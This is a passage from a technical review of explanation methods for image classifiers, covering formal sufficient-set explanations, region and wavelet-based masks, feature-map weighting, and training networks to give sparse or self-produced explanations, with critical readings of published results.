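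This method, followed by an exact check, gave smaller sets than the leading earlier method, VeriX+, on three of four networks. On a convolutional MNIST network, the average set fell from 160 to 114 pixels and the time from 57 to 34 seconds. On the fourth network, a fully connected one for traffic signs, the method was about six times as fast, but its sets were larger, at 333 pixels instead of 313. The paper nevertheless describes its explanations as consistently smaller.

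### What the user still has to set

The allowed range has the largest effect. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) gives each feature its own lower and upper limit, which the user has to supply just as they would supply ε. For one handwritten 0, Wu and colleagues found that no pixel had to stay fixed when ε was 1%, so the explanation was empty. The number of free pixels fell as ε increased to 100%.

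A small ε also changes what the explanation means. Suppose a model outputs "yes" whenever one pixel is brighter than 0.5, and that pixel is 0.9. With an ε of 0.05, the pixel can only fall to 0.85, so the empty set is sufficient even though this pixel determines the output. An ε of 0.5 would put the pixel in the explanation. Fixing the pixels in a sufficient set guarantees the class when the other pixels change by at most ε, but may not preserve it if someone replaces the others with black or blur.

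The range is therefore a definitional hyperparameter, like a baseline. Wu and colleagues recommend showing how the explanation changes over a series of ε values and letting the user choose one. For models that predict a number instead of a class, the user must also decide how much the output may change.

The order of removal matters here too. Ignatiev and colleagues removed pixels from the top left to the bottom right, and their explanations ended up in the lower part of the image. Wu and colleagues start with the pixels that least affect the model's confidence when replaced individually. On MNIST, their explanations averaged 181 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. When De Palma and colleagues compared four orders on one traffic-sign network, the average size ranged from 352 to 737 pixels. All of these explanations had the same guarantee, up to the limits of the verifier.

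Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. Their method doesn't need an order when it frees pixels in groups, but it still tests the remaining pixels in some order, and so does the exact check.

The time limit affects minimality but not sufficiency. If the verifier can't decide in time, the search keeps the pixel fixed. Wu and colleagues allowed 300 seconds per test, and De Palma and colleagues allowed 60 seconds on their larger networks. With 100 seconds for a whole MNIST image, Bassan and colleagues' method gave an average of 204 pixels, against 409 for ordinary one-by-one removal. Both would return the same set if they ran to the end, so the size of an unfinished explanation depends partly on how fast the computer is.

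A faster but less precise verifier has a similar effect. When Wu and colleagues used one on MNIST, the average time fell from 175 to 106 seconds, but the average set grew from 181 to 331 pixels. For this reason, Boumazouza and colleagues describe minimality as relative to the verifier.

### Accepting a high probability

Formal explanations are often large because a single counterexample is enough to reject a set. A natural compromise is to require that the class stays the same for most completions:

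$$P\big(f(x')=f(x)\;\big|\;x'_S=x_S\big)\ge\delta$$

If b and c in the earlier rule are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, then {a} keeps the "yes" with probability 75%, so {a} passes at δ = 0.7 but not at δ = 0.8. If b is 1 only 10% of the time, the probability rises to 95%. The user therefore has to choose a probability level and a distribution for the free features.

The compromise doesn't make the smallest set easier to find in theory. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) proves that the relaxed problem is NP^PP-complete. PP covers questions about whether most completions have some property, and NP^PP adds the choice of a set. This class contains Σ₂ᵖ, so the relaxed problem is at least as hard as the exact one in the worst case. The paper also proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest set reasonably well unless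 P = NP.

The relaxed version also loses monotonicity. Suppose a model outputs "yes" unless exactly one of two dice shows a six, and the input is two sixes. With neither die fixed, the output is "yes" in 26 of 36 cases (72%). With one six fixed, it is "yes" only if the other die also shows a six (17%). With both fixed, it is always "yes". At δ = 0.7, one-by-one removal would keep both dice, because removing either one lowers the probability of "yes" to 17%, although the empty set also passes.

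In practice, a single set is easy to check if an estimate is good enough. For a probability of 75%, a thousand random completions would give an estimate with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Anchors, a popular method that looks for nearly sufficient sets, relies on this kind of sampling. Wu and colleagues tested its explanations by keeping the selected parts of 100 MNIST images and blending other images into the rest. When they made 10 such changes per explanation, 85% of the explanations preserved the prediction every time, but only 37% did when they made 1,000.

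Bassan and colleagues used a verifier to check explanations from Anchors and from sufficient input subsets. On MNIST, 25% of the Anchors explanations and 22% of the sufficient input subsets were formally sufficient; on CIFAR-10, 3% and 0% were. These results are a good reason not to treat either method's output as a guarantee. But they don't show that sufficient input subsets fail by their own standard, since that method only requires the prediction to hold under one particular replacement.

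### Impossible inputs and large explanations

A solver considers every combination of values in the allowed range, including combinations that never occur. If a in the earlier rule means "has a steady income", b means "has a mortgage" and c means "owns a home", the rule approves applicants with a steady income unless they have a mortgage but no home. If no applicant has a mortgage but no home, {a} is enough for every real case, but the formal explanation still includes b or c.

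A set of features that is sufficient for every combination of values is also sufficient for the realistic ones, so the guarantee of sufficiency holds even when impossible inputs are included. But including them weakens the claim of minimality, because some features may be in the set only to exclude cases that can't happen. For tabular data, the user could add a constraint such as "anyone with a mortgage owns a home", and the solver would return {a}. For photographs, nobody can write down constraints that separate realistic images from unrealistic ones.

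Wu and colleagues consider arbitrary changes unnecessary and unrealistic, so they use ε to exclude them. This keeps every completion close to the original image, but adversarial examples can be just as close, so the explanation still has to fix enough pixels to rule those out. That may be appropriate where safety depends on the worst case, as in their test on a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. They suggest that with an ε of 5%, the estimate should stay acceptable under modest changes, such as weather-related changes in brightness. But the guarantee holds only while the pixels in the explanation keep their exact values, and the weather would change those too.

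Large explanations can also be correct. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the explanation for a handwritten 2 includes black background pixels, because white strokes there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. A search with a black baseline could leave these pixels out, just as integrated gradients missed the black pixels that indicated a fracture.

This defence doesn't cover pixels that are in the explanation only because the verifier ran out of time. De Palma and colleagues say that one such explanation of an MNIST digit covers too much of the image to be meaningful. They therefore divide the pixels into three groups: those the verifier proved could vary, those for which it found a counterexample, and those it couldn't resolve. Later tests allow the unresolved pixels to vary too, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the largest MNIST network, this gave an average of 207 pixels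 with counterexamples and 249 unresolved ones, in about 74 minutes instead of four hours.

The pixels with counterexamples are more informative than the full set, but they aren't necessarily part of a minimal explanation. In De Palma and colleagues' example with nine features, the standard search proved that the eighth feature could vary. The new search also let the unresolved seventh feature vary, and so found a counterexample for the eighth.

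## Do larger or different units of explanation make smoothing unnecessary?

The formal searches often kept hundreds of pixels, but the count depends on the size of the features. If a 224 by 224 photograph is divided into 25 equal regions, an explanation can consist of just two regions, which together contain about 4,000 pixels. A mask made of these regions also can't contain a faint texture. There are only about 33 million such on/off masks, compared with 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ for single pixels. Gupta and colleagues' theorem was an argument for restricting the search in some way, and larger units do this without a smoothness penalty.

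Someone still has to choose the units. Researchers have tried image regions, the wavelets used in image compression, and the network's own feature maps.

### Pooling scores over regions

Integrated gradients can miss an important pixel even when the pixel differs from the baseline. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, show this with a two-pixel image. The output is 1 when both pixels are 127, and a random value below 0.5 at every other point of a coarse grid. Both pixels matter, because moving either one to another grid value drops the output below 0.5. But in some of the random versions, integrated gradients gave one of them a score of zero, because the score also depends on gradients far from the image. The sum of the two scores is more reliable, since it must equal the total change in output.

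XRAI therefore scores regions. It runs integrated gradients with both a black and a white baseline, so black pixels don't automatically score zero. It then divides the image into segments of similar colour and adds them to an empty mask one at a time, always choosing the remaining segment with the highest average score. This ranks the regions without a penalty weight.

The segmentation has its own settings. To avoid depending on any one of them, Kapishnikov and colleagues segment each image at six scales and choose among the overlapping segments. They discard segments smaller than 20 pixels and widen the rest by 5 pixels to include the edges. They say in a footnote that there are two ways to calculate a segment's gain, and that the one they didn't use for the published results can do better. They don't report how much the maps change with other scales or widths.

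To evaluate the maps, they gradually sharpened a blurred image, as in one of the SLOC tests, and compared the class probability with the information revealed. They also compared the maps with the outlines of objects. Higher is better in both tests:

| Method | Sharpening test, ResNet-50 | Sharpening test, Inception | Match with outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.836 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.703 | 0.742 |
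| Integrated gradients, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.601 | 0.729 |

XRAI starts from the same pixel scores as the method in the last row, so the improvement comes from pooling them.

However, the sharpening test favours connected regions because it measures information by the size of the compressed image file, and scattered sharp pixels take more bytes than a compact patch of the same area. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose this measure because counting pixels would penalise methods that produce coherent regions. The measure may also explain why the TV penalty improved SLOC's result on this kind of test.

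Pooling is a form of smoothing that averages over each segment, so it also loses detail. A 4 by 5 segment, the smallest that XRAI keeps, covers about 200 pixels after widening. A segment containing only a hairline fracture one pixel wide would become at least 11 pixels wide, and the fracture's score would be averaged with that of the healthy bone on either side. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022), which uses XRAI to explain why a model expects people to tap on part of a phone screen, also warns that summarising by region may leave out important details.

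### Searching over patches

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, search for a small set of regions directly. They lay a grid of patches over the image, rank the patches with an existing attribution method, and group patches of similar rank into regions. The patches in a region can therefore come from different parts of the picture. A greedy search then repeatedly adds the region that most increases the sum of four scores:

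- **Confidence:** how certain a specially trained network is about the selected regions.
- **Effectiveness:** how much the selected regions differ from one another.
- **Consistency:** how well the features of the selected regions match those of the target.
- **Collaboration:** how poorly the rest of the image matches the target.

The search has no penalty for size or roughness, but each of its four scores has a weight. Chen and colleagues set all four weights to 1 and conclude that they need little attention. Their results only partly support this. On photographs of birds, the default weights gave an insertion score of 0.726. Raising the consistency weight to 20 (0.728) or removing the confidence score (0.717) changed this little, but raising the confidence weight to 20 lowered it to 0.598. Chen and colleagues report no results for confidence weights between 1 and 20.

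They also give a proof that the greedy search reaches at least 63% of the best possible total for a given number of regions. The proof requires that adding a region never lowers the total, which isn't true in general. Suppose the features of two regions are a distance of 1 apart. The effectiveness score, which sums each region's distance to its nearest neighbour, is then 2. If the search adds a copy of the first region, the two copies are at distance 0 and the score falls to 1. The proof avoids such cases by assuming that every added region contributes to the explanation.

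The size of the patches matters too. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues took 400 bird photographs that the network had misclassified and looked for patches that supported the correct class, without using a prior ranking. The table gives the highest confidence in the correct class that the search found, averaged over the images:

| Grid | Using up to 25% of the image | Using up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
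| 5 × 5 | 0.260 | 0.451 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.243 | 0.499 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.202 | 0.524 |
| 12 × 12 | 0.167 | 0.547 |

Smaller patches gave better results when the search could use the whole image, but worse results when the explanation had to be small. Apart from rounding, each patch in the 5 × 5 grid consists of four patches from the 10 × 10 grid, so every explanation available on the coarse grid is also available on the fine one. The worse results must therefore come from the greedy search missing better explanations, perhaps because a single small patch has little effect until its neighbours are also selected. Larger units can help a search find a small explanation, even though they limit how small it can be.

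The best size also depends on the data. For correctly classified images, Chen and colleagues use 98 regions for faces and 25 for birds, because a finer division worked better on faces and a coarser one on birds. Their prior ranking also matters, since replacing the ranked groups with separate patches on the same 10 × 10 grid lowered the insertion score for birds from 0.726 to 0.616.

SLOC's results from 2025 were less sensitive to patch size, but SLOC uses patches only to decide what to hide and still gives each pixel its own score.

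### The smallest set depends on the coordinates

Instead of grouping pixels, a method can describe the image in different terms. Most work of this kind builds on Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*. The name comes from data compression, where "rate" is the amount of data kept and "distortion" is the resulting error. They keep the features in a set S, replace the others with random values, and measure the average change in the model's output Φ:

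$$D(S)=\mathbb E\Big[\tfrac12\big(\Phi(x)-\Phi(y)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here y is the partly randomised input. The aim is to find the smallest set whose distortion is at most ε. Because this set is very hard to compute, the method instead minimises D(s) + λ‖s‖₁ over masks s with values from 0 to 1.

The objective has no smoothness term, but λ still needs a value. Macdonald and colleagues tuned their settings on one image per dataset and chose λ = 0.5 for MNIST and λ = 0.05 for STL-10, a set of colour photographs. These values depend on the scale of the output, which here was the class score before the softmax. If the output had been a probability, D could never exceed 0.5, so with the MNIST value of λ, keeping a single pixel would add as much to the objective as losing the prediction completely.

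*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends the objective to other descriptions of the input, and applies it to images, audio and simulations of cities. The choice of description can change the size of the minimum set. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" if a point on a map lies roughly north-east of the origin. In ordinary coordinates, the minimum set has two members, because neither the horizontal nor the vertical position is enough alone. In polar coordinates, which give a direction and a distance, the direction is enough. The function and the point are the same in both cases, so the number of features the model needs is defined only for a particular choice of features.

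This makes the unit a definitional hyperparameter, and a method can make its explanations look smaller by choosing units that suit them.

### Wavelets and the preference for blocks

*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) applies this objective to wavelets. Its method, CartoonX, represents an image by its wavelet coefficients, which record averages over large areas and differences at finer and finer scales. The mask keeps or removes these coefficients instead of pixels.

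The Haar wavelet is the simplest example. For a strip of eight pixels, it has eight coefficients: the overall average, the difference between the two halves, a difference within each half, and a difference within each of the four pairs of neighbours. Suppose some of the pixels have the value 1 and the rest are 0:

| Bright pixels | Number of bright pixels | On/off changes | Non-zero Haar coefficients |
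|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (the left half) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3–6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2–5 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 only | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The left half has two nonzero coefficients, the average and the difference between the halves. The single pixel has four, the average and one difference at each of the three scales. A penalty on the number of coefficients is therefore lower for the left half, although it has four times as many bright pixels. The objective has no TV term, but the preference for smoothness is now built into the basis, the set of patterns that the coefficients multiply.

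The Haar basis also favours some positions over others. A block of four pixels can need two, three or six coefficients, depending on where it lies. TV gives pixels 2–5 and 3–6 the same penalty, but in the Haar basis one of these blocks needs twice as many coefficients as the other, for reasons unrelated to the model.

Similarly, on real images, CartoonX's explanations consisted of large squares with the Haar wavelet, whereas the other wavelets Kolek and colleagues tried gave consistent results. They say that CartoonX needs no additional smoothness hyperparameters. It does not need an additional penalty weight for smoothness, but the user still chooses the wavelet, the number of scales (five in their experiments) and the noise that replaces removed coefficients. Replacing the removed coefficients with zeros instead gave much less meaningful explanations.

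CartoonX also still has a penalty weight λ. Judged by eye across several values of λ, it was less sensitive to the choice than the same method applied to pixels. On 100 ImageNet photographs, it also preserved the model's output better than the pixel version when both kept the same share of coefficients.

CartoonX produces a simplified picture instead of a map. Large smooth areas need few coefficients and fine details need many, so a sharp detail that survives should be important to the classifier. In one example, a network classified a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper". The CartoonX picture looked like a man holding a baby, which suggests a reason for the mistake. However, simplifying a picture could create this resemblance even if the network had used something else. The search also tests colour images with noise in place of the removed coefficients, whereas the reader sees a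 greyscale image with those coefficients set to zero. The search has therefore not shown that the displayed picture is sufficient.

Later work still uses this objective. *RW-Net* (2025), a paper on classifying three-dimensional point clouds, first describes CartoonX as having a limit on the number of coefficients, then replaces the limit with the same λ penalty so that gradient descent can solve the problem.

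### Keeping edges without keeping everything around them

In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) object to smooth pixel masks because relevant and irrelevant details often lie close together. For example, a smooth mask can't keep a harp and leave out the child playing it. Their method, CartoonX, doesn't fully solve this, since its pictures can contain blurry areas that are hard to interpret.

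Their alternative, ShearletX, uses shearlets, which resemble wavelets but are elongated and point in many directions. They can represent a long edge with fewer coefficients. With 𝒮 for the shearlet transform and u for random noise, the search maximises

$$\mathbb E_u\Big[f_c\big(\mathcal S^{-1}(m\odot\mathcal S(x)+(1-m)\odot u)\big)\Big]-\lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1-\lambda_2\big\lVert\mathcal S^{-1}(m\odot\mathcal S(x))\big\rVert_1$$

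The first penalty limits the number of coefficients, and the second limits the total brightness of the resulting picture, which removes the blurry areas. A black pixel adds nothing to the second penalty and a white one adds the maximum, so keeping dark evidence incurs a smaller penalty than keeping bright evidence.

ShearletX removes the TV weight but still has two penalty weights, the same number as a pixel mask with size and TV penalties. Kolek and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 2, and say that many other combinations are possible for more or less sparse explanations. When they used wavelets with the same two penalties, they set λ₂ to 10. For one test that required keeping more of the pixels, they lowered both of ShearletX's weights to 0.5. The right weights therefore depend on both the unit and the purpose.

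ShearletX also has far more values to adjust than a pixel mask. For a 256 by 256 image, it has 49 coefficients per pixel, or about 3.2 million mask values. Kolek and colleagues prove that masking shearlet coefficients can't create new edges in an idealised image with unlimited resolution, which limits adversarial masks even with this many values to adjust. The coefficients shrink very quickly at finer scales in smooth parts of such an image, but slowly at edges. Masking multiplies them by numbers between 0 and 1, which can't make them shrink more slowly, so a smooth area can't become an edge.

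Real images have limited resolution, so they also measured how many edges each method invents:

$$\text{hallucination score}=\frac{\text{edges in the explanation but not in the image}}{\text{edges in the image}}$$

On 500 ImageNet photographs, pixel masks without a smoothness constraint had extremely high scores. One of them produced a false outline of a barn in a picture that the network had classified as "barn". Fong and colleagues' smooth masks scored almost zero. ShearletX scored somewhat higher than the smooth masks on average, but its worst scores were far lower than those of the unconstrained masks.

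These results are good evidence that a change of basis can prevent one kind of adversarial mask. But an explanation can mislead even if it adds no edges. For a photograph of a soccer ball that a network had misclassified as "iron", ShearletX produced an explanation in the shape of an iron. Kolek and colleagues interpret this shape as what the classifier detected. The search might instead have assembled it by keeping some of the ball's real edges and removing others, which the theorem allows and the hallucination score doesn't detect. A soundness test would help distinguish these possibilities.

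Kolek and colleagues also scored each explanation by dividing the fraction of the class probability it retained by the fraction of the image's information it retained. ShearletX scored higher than smooth pixel masks on all three of their measures of information. But this ratio can be higher for explanations that are too small. An explanation that keeps half of the probability with 1% of the information scores 50, while one that keeps all of the probability with 5% of the information scores only 20.

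Explanations with this finer detail took about 54 seconds each to compute, compared with 12 for a smooth pixel mask and 8 for the wavelet version with the same penalties. Colours can also change if the classification doesn't depend on them.

### Weighting the network's own feature maps

Grad-CAM and similar methods take a weighted sum of a network's feature maps, with weights set by a fixed formula. *Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres et al., 2023) optimises the weights for each image instead. It combines the maps from a chosen layer, enlarges and rescales the result to form a mask, multiplies the mask by the image, and adjusts the weights to maximise the class score. The method adjusts only these weights, not individual mask pixels, and needs no TV term to keep the mask smooth.

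The smoothness comes mainly from the layer's low resolution, not from having few weights. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps for a 224 by 224 image, but each is only 7 by 7. If the weights could take any value, 49 linearly independent maps would be enough to produce every possible 7 by 7 pattern. Enlarging the 7 by 7 result rules out fine patterns, much as it did with Fong and Vedaldi's 28 by 28 masks.

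The choice of layer therefore partly controls how smooth the explanation is, as a smoothing weight would. In the last layer, each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, which is too coarse for a hairline fracture. An earlier layer with 56 by 56 maps would reduce this to 4 pixels, but would also leave more room for adversarial patterns. Chen and colleagues point out that the choice of layer strongly affects the quality of the explanation in all methods based on feature maps.

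Opti-CAM maximises the class score, which doesn't favour small masks, as in the preservation game with λ = 0. DD-CAM looks for a small set of feature maps, but Opti-CAM doesn't.

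## Can a model be trained so that its explanations are sparse?

Most of the methods so far try to better explain a fixed model. A developer who controls training can instead change the model so that a simple method, such as a plain gradient, gives a sparse map. This is usually done with adversarial training, which also made maps less sensitive to hyperparameters in Bansal and colleagues' tests.

### A penalty that comes from the attack

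Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, explain the effect with a linear classifier. The classifier predicts +1 if the sum of wᵢxᵢ over the features is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin is this sum multiplied by the correct label y, and ordinary training minimises g(−margin) for some increasing function g.

In adversarial training, an attacker can first change every feature by up to ε. The most damaging attack moves each feature by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin, which costs ε|wᵢ| per feature. The total cost is ε times the L1 norm of the weights, so the training loss becomes

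$$g\big(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1-y\langle w,x\rangle\big)$$

Nobody added an L1 penalty, but the loss contains one, and its strength is ε.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and a feature supports the correct label by 0.05 on average. A weight of 0.1 on that feature raises the average margin by 0.005 but lets the attacker lower it by 0.01, so training tends to shrink the weight. With the same weight, a feature with an average support of 0.5 raises the margin by 0.05, and the attacker can still lower it by only 0.01, so the feature is worth keeping. Chalasani and colleagues prove a version of this for a single training step. If a feature is independent of the others for a given label and its support is below ε, the step shrinks its weight on average. The theorem doesn't describe the weights at the end of training.

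Sparse weights then give sparse attributions. For a model F that applies any smooth function to the weighted sum, integrated gradients with baseline u has an exact formula:

$$IG_i=\big[F(x)-F(u)\big]\,\frac{w_i(x_i-u_i)}{\sum_j w_j(x_j-u_j)}$$

A feature with zero weight gets a score of zero.

Chalasani and colleagues tested whether this carries over to deep networks. They measured sparsity by the Gini index of the absolute scores, and reported the gain over ordinary training because some inputs, such as mostly black MNIST images, already give concentrated maps. They also trained models with an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights. Mushroom (is a mushroom edible?) and Spambase (is an email spam?) are tables, for which they used logistic regression. The image datasets used convolutional networks:

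| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Gini gain, L1 on weights | Accuracy lost, adversarial | Accuracy lost, L1 on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

On tabular data, an ordinary L1 penalty does almost as well as adversarial training, as the derivation suggests. On images, adversarial training gives a much larger gain. The pairs in the table don't have equal accuracy, but Chalasani and colleagues also varied the strength of both methods, and adversarial training gave the better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

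The strength ε is easier to interpret than most penalty weights because it has the same units as the input. For CIFAR-10 it was 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the network learned to withstand a change of one brightness level per pixel.

### Choosing the attack to shape the map

In a linear model, the weights are also the gradient. In a deep network they aren't, which explains why an L1 penalty on the weights does so little for the map. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, show that adversarial training penalises the gradient itself. For a small enough ε, the loss L changes almost linearly with the input, so

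$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x L(x)\rVert_1$$

This is the gradient of the loss, not of the class score. But with the usual cross-entropy loss, it equals the gradient map of the correct class's probability multiplied by a single number, so the two maps are equally concentrated.

Other limits on the attacker give other penalties. If the attacker can change each patch of the image by a total distance of ε, instead of each pixel by ε, the penalty becomes the sum of the patches' gradient lengths. Two pixels with gradients of 3 and 4 add 3 + 4 = 7 to the penalty if they are in separate patches, but only √(3² + 4²) = 5 if they are in the same patch. Training therefore favours connected maps, without a smoothing step when the user computes the explanation.

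Gong and colleagues trained an EfficientNet on Imagenette with several of these penalties. DiffROAR, one of their measures, removes the highest-scoring pixels from the images, retrains a network, and compares its accuracy with that of a network retrained without the lowest-scoring pixels. A higher value means that the map did better at finding pixels that help with the task:

| Penalty on the gradient | Strength | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
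|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.465 | 1.8 | 89.0 |
| L1 | 0.01 | 0.567 | 3.0 | 90.5 |
| L1 | 0.05 | 0.620 | 2.1 | 84.1 |
| L1 | 0.10 | 0.655 | 2.0 | 78.9 |
| Patches | 0.10 | 0.501 | 2.6 | 86.8 |
| Patches | 1.00 | 0.527 | 0.4 | 83.8 |
| L1 plus squared gradient | 0.01 and 0.05 | 0.574 | 3.2 | 87.7 |

A weak L1 penalty made the maps sparser without reducing accuracy. At the strongest L1 setting, the network lost 10 percentage points of accuracy, although Gong and colleagues describe the drops as zero or minor. DiffROAR also fell as the L1 penalty grew from 0.01 to 0.10, so the sparsest maps weren't the most informative.

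Adding the gradient penalty directly to the ordinary training loss didn't produce structured maps, which they attribute to the penalty being hard to optimise. Training with random noise helped less than adversarial training.

They argue that their approach avoids a drawback of sparsifying a map afterwards. On a deletion test, a sparsified gradient map did 3% worse than the original map after 20 steps and 36% worse after 100. Ties between zero scores may explain part of that gap, as with Sunger and colleagues' sparsest masks. An adversarially trained network doesn't need the extra step because its map is still the plain gradient. But the map is faithful only to the new network, and the comparison doesn't show whether it also describes the network that ordinary training would have produced.

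Training can also make a network rely on the parts of an image that people prefer. In another experiment, Gong and colleagues used a dataset of bird photographs that records where experts looked, and allowed the attacker larger changes outside those areas. The overlap between the top 5% of the map and the experts' gaze rose from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. A developer may want such a network, but its maps are poor evidence that networks naturally rely on the areas experts look at.

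### Smoothing inside the network

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi combine adversarial training with smoothing. After the network's first block, they blur each feature map with a 3 by 3 filter, pass the result through a learned layer that mixes the maps, and add it to the originals. These are the results for plain gradients:

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
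|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Imagenette | Accuracy | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The sparsity comes from adversarial training, and smoothing changes the Gini index by only 0.01. Accuracy fell much more than in Chalasani and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, probably because the attacker could change each pixel by a tenth of its range, or about 25 brightness levels, compared with one level in their test. The result was worst on Imagenette, where accuracy fell by 25 points and the Gini index rose by 0.02. Gong and colleagues got a far better result on the same images with a different network and training procedure, so the accuracy lost for a given gain in sparsity can't be predicted from the dataset alone.

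The smoothing is meant to make the maps more stable. With it, the maps changed less when the input contained noise, especially on Imagenette. It also improved relative output stability, which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the model's output scores, so lower is better. On Imagenette, the value was 2.74 for ordinary training, 2.88 for adversarial training and 2.77 with smoothing.

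This measure may be unfair to adversarial training. A robust network's output changes less when the input changes, which makes the denominator smaller. A sparse map also has many scores near zero, where even a tiny change is relatively large. The value can therefore get worse even if the map changes less.

The benefit of the Gaussian filter is also uncertain. The published formula for its width gives a standard deviation of about 34 for a 224-pixel image. Over a 3 by 3 window, a Gaussian that wide has almost equal weights, so it is practically a mean filter. Yet the version with a mean filter scored 2.52 on Imagenette. The difference in score between these two nearly identical filters is larger than the improvement credited to the Gaussian one, which suggests that much of it is chance variation between training runs.

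Sixty-five graduate students rated whether maps from the three kinds of network made them trust the model's classification. The average ratings out of 5 were 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. The images came from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the more trusted networks were about 10 points less accurate.

### Networks that output a sufficient set

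A sparse gradient map still isn't a sufficient set. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train a network to produce one along with each prediction. The network has a second output that gives every feature a score between 0 and 1, and the set S contains the features that score at least 0.5. During training, the network processes each input twice, once whole and once with the features outside S replaced. The loss has three parts:

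$$L = L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda L_{\text{faith}}+\xi L_{\text{card}}$$

- L_pred penalises wrong predictions on the whole input.
- L_faith penalises the network if its prediction on the masked input differs from its prediction on the whole one.
- L_card adds up the feature scores, which favours small sets.

The developer can replace the other features with a fixed baseline, with random values, or with an attack that changes them by up to ε to try to alter the prediction. The attack approximates the formal definition of sufficiency, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the explanation is sufficient.

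The next table uses the attack, with an ε of 0.12. "Gradient search" is Fong and Vedaldi's method, and "sufficient" gives the percentage of sets that withstood the attack:

| Dataset | Method | Pixels kept (%) | Sufficient (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Trained network | 1.4 | 99.3 | Under 0.001 |
| | Sufficient input subsets | 2.4 | 98.1 | 4.3 |
| | Gradient search | 40.4 | 97.6 | 1.1 |
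| CIFAR-10 | Trained network | 13.0 | 90.4 | Under 0.001 |
| | Sufficient input subsets | 0.9 | 84.6 | 195 |
| | Gradient search | 60.7 | 92.4 | 15 |
| ImageNet | Trained network | 0.5 | 80.9 | Under 0.001 |
| | Sufficient input subsets | 0.2 | 77.3 | 262 |
| | Gradient search | 79.0 | 90.9 | 267 |

The difference in speed is enormous. Accuracy rose by 0.15 points on MNIST, and fell by 2.0 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet.

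The explanation sizes are harder to compare because Bassan and colleagues ran the other methods on ordinarily trained networks. Separating the effect of the training from that of the explanation method would require running the other methods on the new network too.

The small sets on MNIST, which average about 11 pixels, are also less impressive than they look. When Bassan and colleagues replaced all the other pixels with black, only 11.8% of the sets preserved the prediction, which is close to the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The attack leaves most of the digit visible, and it changes nearly 99% of the pixels during training, so the procedure is close to ordinary adversarial training. The network probably withstands the attack because it is robust everywhere, not because those 11 pixels identify the digit. When the researchers trained a network with black as the replacement,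 the sets grew to 23.7% of the image, 96.5% of them preserved the prediction when the other pixels were black, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

On text, the trained network's sets were large. For SNLI, with a mask token replacing the hidden words, they contained 39% of the words, and 95.9% of the sets were sufficient. On the ordinary network, the sets from sufficient input subsets contained 13% of the words, but only 49% of those sets were sufficient. The training lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. When Bassan and colleagues replaced the hidden words with random ones instead, only 44.8% of the trained network's sets were still sufficient.

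The same network chooses the set and reads the masked input, so it could also learn to encode the class in its choice of words, a problem similar to the one with Carter and colleagues' selected pixels. For example, it could keep an early word for one class and a late word for another, then recognise the class from the remaining word's position. The set would be sufficient without containing the original evidence. The SNLI result is consistent with such a code, but the network may simply have had little exposure to random words.

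### The settings move into training

Users of these networks don't have to choose a penalty weight, because plain gradients have no settings and the self-explaining network outputs its set directly. Developers, however, have to choose ε for adversarial training, or λ, ξ, a cutoff and a type of replacement for a self-explaining network.

For images, Bassan and colleagues fixed λ and the cutoff, then searched over seven values of ξ and six learning rates. They chose a ξ of 10⁻⁷ for MNIST, 10⁻⁸ for CIFAR-10 and 10⁻⁹ for ImageNet. Training the ImageNet network took about 80 hours, compared with 21 for ordinary training. As ξ approached zero in an MNIST test, the sets settled at half the image, apparently because the random starting scores fell evenly on either side of the cutoff and then barely changed.

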